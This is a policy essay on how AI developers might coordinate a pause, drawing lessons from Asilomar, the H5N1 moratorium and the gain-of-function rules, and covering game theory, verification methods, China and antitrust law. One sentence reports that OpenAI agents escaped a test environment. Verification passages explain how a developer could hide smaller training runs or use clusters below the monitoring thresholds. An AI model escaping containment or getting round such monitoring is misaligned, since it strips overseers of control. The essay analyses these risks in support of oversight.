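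Besides outlining rules, the participants at the meeting realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They expected this to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they agreed to give improved strains freely to anyone who wanted them.

### How the NIH guidelines matched barriers to risk

NIH took another 16 months to turn the outline into guidelines, and told researchers to follow the Asilomar recommendations in the meantime. The first full draft drew many letters, most complaining that it was too lax (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, 1976). A new subcommittee rewrote the draft. In December 1975 the full committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976).

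*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how the guidelines worked. Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* had two ratings, one for the room and one for the organism. The room ratings ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility of which only a few existed. The lowest organism rating, EK1, meant the standard laboratory strain, which seldom settles in the gut. EK2 required scientists to weaken the bacterium or the DNA that carried the new genes, and to show in laboratory tests that the genes would hardly ever survive outside the lab. EK3 required further tests in animals. The ratings below are for experiments that inserted an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA.

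| Source of the DNA | Room | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in the lowest hazard class that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Primate DNA needed the strongest barriers because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. A researcher who purified a piece of bird DNA to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes could earn a rating one step lower on either scale, P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 organism for approval, so primate experiments could go ahead only in the few P4 facilities. Anyone without access to a P4 facility had a good reason to help develop safer bacteria.

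No law backed the NIH guidelines. Scientists applying for NIH funding had to estimate the hazards of their experiments, state which barriers they would use and certify that they had them. Their institutions had to set up biohazard committees that could inspect the equipment, and the NIH panels that judged the science also checked the risk estimates. The guidelines took effect at once for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. By early 1977, the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Defense had applied them to their grantees too.

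The NIH guidelines did not cover private companies. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate everyone, with measures ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium, but none reached the floor in 1977 or 1978. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) reports that most companies chose to comply anyway. The bills may have helped, since a company that ignored the guidelines would have given Congress a reason to pass a law.

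NIH had deliberately set the barriers high and planned to lower them as evidence came in. By 1978 it had concluded that they were needlessly restrictive, and in 1981 it exempted research with the standard strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee instead kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH proposed a successor in August 2026, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) still relies on funding terms. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the new policy to all its research with biohazards, whoever pays for it.

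### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar can point out that the scientists saw a possible danger before anybody was hurt, gave up promising experiments and accepted stricter rules than they had proposed. Much of this happened in public, with sixteen reporters at the conference and members of the public speaking at an NIH hearing on the draft rules a year later. The caution also turned out to be more than enough. NIH said in 1976 that it knew of no hazardous organism created by the technique, and Johnson wrote in 1982 that many people thought the early estimates of risk were exaggerated.

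Critics can use the same records to argue that scientists kept the decision to themselves. The 1974 letter called for a meeting of "involved scientists", though four lawyers also attended the Asilomar conference. Participants discussed whether and how the work could resume safely, but not whether the public wanted it to resume. Singer lists 14 members of the NIH committee for July 1976, and only one, Emmette Redford of a school of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. David Hogness, who led the first drafting subcommittee, had signed the letter and was himself running the kind of experiments the rules would cover. NIH brought in six non-biologists only at the end of 1978, when the main rules were more than two years old.

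The critics are right that scientists from the field largely wrote the rules, although NIH did consult advisers on law, ethics and consumer affairs before it issued the guidelines. It is harder to show that this harmed the public, because the risk proved small and the rules erred on the strict side. But the scientists couldn't have known in 1975 that the risk was small, and if it had been serious, a committee drawn so heavily from the field might have been slow to admit it. AI developers who want to write their own standard have the same weakness, and they can't count on the risk proving small.

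### The H5N1 moratorium

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. On 20 December that year the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the main conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

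A month later, 39 flu researchers, including the two teams, announced a 60-day pause. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with the live ones they already had. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US biosecurity board that had advised the government, welcomed the pause. But he told CIDRAP, in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, that it was "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

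The pause applied to experiments, but it arose from a dispute about publication that ended within five months. In March 2012 the biosecurity board reversed its advice, though 6 of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing some details of Fouchier's study. The journals then printed both papers in full.

Governments meanwhile disagreed about how secure the laboratories needed to be. Canada decided that a version of the virus able to spread efficiently between people belonged in level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind. A Dutch advisory commission thought that the enhanced level 3 conditions Fouchier had used were still appropriate. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) cited both decisions as evidence that countries had done their reviews. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the moratorium over,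 saying its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

The United States, which had helped fund both studies, had not finished its rules. Fouchier said the researchers hadn't waited for them because nobody knew how long they would take, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Once the voluntary pause ended, whether researchers could resume depended on who funded their work. Fouchier planned to restart his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US agencies.

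The US rules followed in February. They added two levels of review and seven criteria for H5N1 proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*. To get funding, a researcher had to show that the virus could also evolve naturally, that the question was very important to public health and that no feasible safer method would answer it. Amy Patterson, who was in charge of science policy at the NIH, conceded in WGBH's *Feds set new rules for controversial bird flu research* (2013) that these decisions would involve judgement calls. According to CIDRAP's *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research*, she also said that the two studies that caused the uproar would probably have passed, though with more thought at the start. The year of debate seems to have improved the review procedure without making it clearer which experiments were acceptable.

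Several people objected to resuming the research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said resuming was "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He said that researchers and funders with a stake in the work had dominated handpicked panels, and that the World Health Organization and NIH had promised a broad discussion like Asilomar but never held it, though Asilomar was less broad than he implied. *Nature*'s editors also regretted the lack of an independent analysis, but thought the pause had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of laboratory precautions. Osterholm trusted both teams and wanted the research done, but doubted that anyone had worked out how to share the results without helping less careful laboratories or terrorists.

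### The gain-of-function funding pause

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in US federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. The halt covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or easier to catch. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

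The halt lasted until December 2017, when the health department (HHS) adopted a framework that also replaced the 2013 H5N1 rules. If a funding agency expected a project to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a department panel, which weighed the risks and benefits before the agency could fund it. The agency could still fund the project if both it and the panel thought the work was worth the risk.

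A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to replace this framework on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function work. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

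The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one. If a project only might have such an outcome, a single independent body reviews it, within 90 days if possible. Scientists must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from getting more for up to five years.

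The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their own guidance and the review body exists. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

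US officials have written four sets of rules for this research since 2013, whereas NIH has been amending the same DNA guidelines since 1976. The difference arose partly because thousands of harmless experiments gave NIH grounds to relax its guidelines, while a run of safe years is weak evidence about the risk from a virus that could start a pandemic if it escaped once. Procedure probably mattered too. From 1978, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, so people who disliked a rule had a way to change it without replacing the whole text.

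### How AI companies differ

AI has one clear advantage over these fields, because fewer people would have to agree to a pause. Berg's committee had to persuade molecular biologists everywhere, and the H5N1 moratorium had 39 signatories even though the field was small. A pause in frontier AI development would need agreement from a small group of chief executives.

Public funders did most of the enforcing in biology. NIH could refuse grants, so universities that relied on them had to comply. The US Government concedes in a footnote to its 2026 policy that it needs further legislation to stop gain-of-function research that others fund. AI developers have no common funder, and the investors and customers who supply their money have no reason to insist on a pause. To have the same power over developers, a government would need a licensing law or control of something they all need, such as advanced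 chips.

Molecular biologists also stopped before there was much to sell. The Asilomar statement notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet, and the US Supreme Court didn't allow patents on engineered organisms until 1980, four years after the guidelines. Scientists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery. AI developers would stop when they already had products on the market, and OpenAI complained after 11 days that it had lost ground.

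Cheating would be easier to hide in AI in one respect, because a developer can profit from a secret model by using it internally to write code or speed up research. Biologists do research in order to publish it, and NIH asked journal editors to have authors describe the barriers they had used, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to keep quiet about the result or confess. But training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is harder to hide than a forbidden DNA experiment on a laboratory bench.

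Time is a bigger problem, because these rules took much longer to write than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants new AI models to wait. NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after the Berg letter. The US rules on H5N1 took 13 months from the start of that pause, and the 2017 framework took more than three years. Developers could shorten the wait as the biologists did, by resuming work under strict provisional rules while a committee wrote the permanent ones. The participants at Asilomar agreed on provisional rules in a few days.

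They could do that because containment doesn't require much understanding of the danger. A sealed room and a weakened bacterium protect people from a harmful gene even if nobody knows which gene is harmful. Anthropic loosely based its safety levels on those of biological laboratories. A biologist in 1976 could use the source of the DNA to look up the right level before starting an experiment, but an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. AI systems, unlike *E. coli*, can also look for ways out of containment, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment.

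## Getting rival developers to stop and checking that they have

AI developers have no common funder to punish them for continuing, so each will stop only if stopping looks worthwhile given what it expects its rivals to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead companies to spend less on safety than any of them would like. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others fall behind unless they do the same. If they all cut safety work, their positions in the race stay roughly the same, but their products are riskier.

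### Why each developer keeps going

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. Each values continuing alone at 4, both pausing at 3, both continuing at 2 and pausing alone at 1.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If A expects B to continue, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. Either way, A does better by continuing, and so does B. Both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

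Askell and colleagues give a general test for when a company should cooperate. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will pause. A should pause only if

3p + 1(1 − p) > 4p + 2(1 − p).

The left side comes to 1 + 2p and the right side to 2 + 2p, so the condition never holds. Even if A trusted B completely, A wouldn't pause, because A would only be more certain of getting 4 by continuing development.

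### How a shared danger changes the choice

These payoffs leave out the possibility that an AI disaster would ruin both companies. Suppose a disaster leaves each with nothing, and its chance is 30% if one developer continues and 50% if both do. Continuing alone is then worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and pausing alone is worth 0.7. If both continue, each gets 1, and if both pause, each still gets 3.

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, since its payoff is 3 rather than 2.8, but prefers to continue if B continues, since its payoff is 1 rather than 0.7. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The same test now shows that A should pause if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to pause. Assurance that B will pause can therefore change A's choice, so it is worth paying for inspectors who can provide it.

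Developers may disagree about which game they are playing. With these payoffs, continuing alone is better than pausing together until its chance of causing a disaster reaches 25%, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. A company that puts the chance at 10% is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and a more worried rival that knows this has little reason to pause. Evidence about the danger could therefore help bring about a pause as much as a competitor's promise to stop.

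Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a fuller version in which two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how quickly disaster tends to strike if both race:

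- Below (1 − g)(α − β), two evenly matched firms can't keep up a lasting agreement to stay level with safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and all-out racing can't.

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing. Multiplying it by α − β gives the extra profit growth when both firms race. Above the first cutoff, the danger outweighs that growth. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because pacing then slows firms less.

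In the middle range, which resembles the stag hunt, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can ruin a deal. They add a delay before each firm can see what its rival has built internally. If the delay is too long, a firm can build a valuable lead before its rival responds, and pacing breaks down. The firms in their model care only about profit, not the public's losses. They also agree on the size of the risk, which real developers don't.

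### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a developer would gain G by secretly breaking a pause, and an inspector would catch it with probability q and impose a penalty F. Cheating then brings an expected G − qF, compared with nothing for complying. The developer has a reason to comply if

q × F > G.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $5.7 billion a month. If cheating on a pause would gain it a tenth of a month's revenue, $567 million, a penalty would have to exceed about $630 million to deter it with a 90% chance of detection. The penalty would have to exceed $1.13 billion with a 50% chance, and a full month's revenue with a 10% chance.

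This assumes that a company that cheats keeps its gain after being caught. If the agreement also barred the company from using the forbidden model, and this removed the whole gain, the penalty needed at a 50% chance of being caught would fall to $567 million. But a tenth of a month's revenue may be far too low an estimate of the gain, because a company that secretly automated its own research might win a lead worth more than any fine it could pay.

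The penalty could instead be the end of the pause. In the first example, a cheat gains 1 by getting 4 instead of 3. If its rival finds out and resumes work, both get 2, so detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must therefore be at least one half. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to two rival countries. With illustrative payoffs of 3.2 for an undetected breach, 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for a race, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough, since 0.7 ÷ 2.2 is about 0.32. A country that cheated would still escape timely detection 68% of the time, which many governments would find unacceptable.

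Full compliance is less likely in larger groups. If each developer independently complies with probability 0.9, the chance that all comply is 81% for two developers and about 53% (0.9⁶) for six. For a group of six to have a 90% chance of full compliance, each member would have to be about 98% reliable.

In practice, the companies' decisions wouldn't be independent. A good inspector would make every company more reliable, and news of one breach might lead the rest to resume development. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent a mistake or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. An agreement among six companies would therefore need smaller penalties for smaller breaches, so that a late report or a disputed experiment didn't end the pause.

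### What inspectors could check

Companies would probably keep serving customers during a pause, so their data centres would stay busy. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running finished models) and look for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to carry out such checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

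| Method | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A record of what each chip has done | A supplier or owner might tamper with the chip |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the records show | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers to check the records |
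| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Staff may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and recruitment | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three methods that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view of the technology in an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), but argued that physical access can often take its place. Inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would track the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies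 make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run across several buildings.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the owner used them. In compute accounting, a data centre logs the work its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time is long enough for a forbidden training run.

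Records that easily rule out a very large training run may not rule out a smaller one. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 96% of that time, 288,000 chip-hours remain. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would need 20 years of unexplained time to hide it. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 694,000 chip-hours, which the operator could hide within three months.

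Power meters could provide a check that doesn't depend on the operator's records. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each observation lasted five minutes, so a data centre that was not training AI would set off about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would need to combine many readings before accusing anyone. The method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

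Large training projects also involve many people, some of whom may object to breaking an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including full-time on-site inspectors, AI tools that search a company's code for forbidden work, and signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions. Scher also suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. At that rate, someone who exposed a breach that led to a $1.13 billion penalty would receive at least $113 million.

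### What stays hard to see

Inspectors are much more likely to find a large training run than the small experiments that can produce technical innovations. A study cited by Scher found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would require monitoring for any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). About half of the innovations in the study could therefore have come from clusters too small to require monitoring.

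Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at scale, so a secret group would eventually want a larger test, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, and most would avoid research that could send them to prison. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But AI systems do a growing share of this research, and they are easy to copy and have no colleagues to report them.

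Better methods also weaken any limit based on computing power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years at the slower rate, or in just over one year at the faster rate. Inspectors would then have to lower the limit and monitor many more buildings, or restrict the research itself.

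This is less of a problem for a short pause. Over three months, even the faster rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about three, and inspectors could allow for that by setting a lower limit at the start. For a pause of several years, inspectors would need some control over research, which would require far more intrusion into laboratories and private lives.

### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

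The most influential objection in Washington is that China would keep going. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. Chinese officials have similar fears. Baker and colleagues write that both governments appear to have retreated from stricter rules on AI because neither wants to fall behind the other.

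Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, accept part of the objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan also assumes a six-month gap but allows 12 months for catching up, because once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader's discoveries. Gan calculated this figure as the amount of copying needed to produce the AI Futures Project's 12-month estimate, and nobody has measured it. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in about six months, so the two estimates differ mainly over how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. On either estimate, the United States could pause alone for three months and still be ahead, though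 by less.

The word "lead" also needs defining. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. Military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. This is a good reason not to treat every month of lead as decisive, but it is weaker if AI is about to speed up its own development, because a small gap could then grow quickly.

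The strongest reply is to include China in the pause. Amodei says that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". But *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September proposal also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry called for cooperation on AI and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

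Chip controls both help and hinder a pause. They slow China's research, which gives the United States longer to respond to a breach. Scher and Thiergart add that the controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement. But they also give Beijing a reason to see a pause as a way to keep it behind. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible bargain in which the United States replaces some broad export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. China would gain computing power, and the United States would gain some insight into how China used it.

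Such a bargain would still have to cover sites that neither government wants to open. Barnett warns that countries may keep AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let rivals count them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. A similar right in an AI agreement would do little to reassure a rival if countries were just as reluctant to use it.

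The agreement would also become harder to enforce over time if both countries kept buying chips during a pause, because either could advance faster after breaking it. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

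Gan calculates that the agreement would stop being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. If both countries also carried out verified safety research, it could last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32. Doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start. These figures depend on invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but the resulting advice is sensible. Negotiators should limit the growth of computing power during a pause or require faster detection of violations as the pause goes on.

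A joint pause may also only postpone the danger. If both countries race in Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, and a joint pause of 24 months cuts it to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish developing highly capable AI makes the world safe from the other country's AI. If the second country also finishes, with its weaker safety research, the chance is 79%. A pause with China would therefore need to end in safety standards that both countries follow.

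### Open-weight models and unwilling companies

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are catching up with the most advanced models, according to Axios. During a pause, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded. Barnett writes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that needed 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

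Inspectors could still do much to prevent the training of larger successors. Training one takes a large cluster whether or not the developer plans to publish it, so the same chip monitoring would apply in every country that joined. Barnett worries most about the release of a model that can automate AI research, because its users could then improve AI methods without a large training run. Even if the developer kept such a model private, other countries might never be sure that the developer had deleted every copy. This is a reason to pause before anyone trains such a model, and to start any ban on publishing weights no later than the pause.

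American companies disagree among themselves too. Anthropic and OpenAI have backed a coordinated slowdown, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A US law could bind all American developers, including Meta. Without one, the willing companies could promise to stop only once every company on an agreed list had signed the same promise. This would protect them from pausing alone, but would also give each company on the list a veto.

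They could shorten the list by leaving out any company that couldn't catch up before the pause was due to end. A developer a year behind poses little threat to a three-month pause, provided it can't hire the paused companies' researchers or buy access to their unreleased models. A close competitor is harder to leave out. The others could try to force it to join, for example by agreeing not to sell it computing power, but competition law exists partly to stop companies from acting together against a rival.

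## Making the agreement lawful under competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) bars rivals from agreeing not to compete. For example, cement makers form a cartel if they agree to shut some of their kilns to make cement scarcer and more expensive. AI developers in a coordinated pause would have a different motive, but their agreement would look much the same, because competitors would promise to hold back and their customers would get less than competition would have given them.

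On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and that subscriptions are worth less as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

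*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on press reports and executives' public statements. They cite Amodei's remark that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs still have to show that the executives made an agreement and weren't just voicing similar opinions on the same day.

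### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover many ordinary contracts, so US courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without hearing why the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they benefit it.

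The choice of test could decide a case about a pause, because under the per se rule the developers could not present their evidence of danger. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might well see a coordinated pause as an output restriction, since the term covers limits on developing products as well as on selling them. Developers could reasonably reply that they would keep selling their existing models during the pause. But subscribers pay partly for expected improvements, and the *Buist* plaintiffs are suing over the loss of those improvements.

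The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue whatever the federal agencies decide. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If a court found that a three-month pause had cost each of 20 million subscribers $5 a month, their losses would total $300 million and the companies would owe them $900 million.

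### Three Supreme Court cases

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down limits that the governing body of US college sport had put on televised football games. The Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high", but it applied the rule of reason because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. Developers might ask for the same exception, especially as judges have little experience of AI pauses. However, the Court's reason for the exception seems not to apply to AI companies, which already sell models without agreeing when to pause development.

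A pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the society couldn't justify its ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field.

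Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the possible harm. Developers would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition, for example by letting customers compare the safety of rival models, though this argument is much stronger for common tests than for a halt.

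The third case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), shows how companies can abuse standards. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel conduit makers, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued and won. Allied Tube argued it had only been trying to influence legislation, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and members with something to gain can't bias the process.

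AI developers would face similar temptations. For example, Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme would stop participants from publishing the weights of frontier models. There are good safety reasons for this restriction, but it would also burden companies whose business depends on open weights. If competitors packed the committee that adopted the rule, those companies would have a case much like Indian Head's.

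### Why courts treat a standard more gently than a halt

A safety standard usually leaves developers free to compete. It might require them to show, before releasing a model, that the model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. A company that could show this in a week could win customers while a rival spent three months on it. Under a joint halt, both would have to wait. A standard also gives customers information they couldn't easily gather themselves, which courts can count as a benefit to competition.

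If developers agreed to forbid all training before a set date, a court could treat the agreement as an unlawful output restriction, even if they called it a standard.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests a different kind of standard, a code of ethics that forbids AI professionals to build unsafe AI. For a court to apply the rule of reason, a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association would have to issue the code. The code would also have to avoid directly affecting prices or output, and try to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing less than the professionals they hire. The paper claims only that lawyers could plausibly argue for this treatment. The engineers also had a professional body and a code of ethics, and it would be hard to argue that a code strict enough to stop a training run has no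 direct effect on output.

### How the design of a pause changes the risk

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer that fails a test pauses and the others pause similar work. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Each company can respond to public pressure as it sees fit, even if its rivals make the same choice.

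A company can easily turn its own decision into an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but it would presumably need that consent to assist, and under the charter the companies would work out the details case by case. Felstead thinks the result might count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

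Developers take on the most antitrust risk if they agree to pause by signing a contract with one another. It would be easier to defend separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor, particularly if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests that leave it no discretion. But one developer's failed test would still stop its rivals' work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers. If a law required the pause, developers would not break antitrust law by obeying it.

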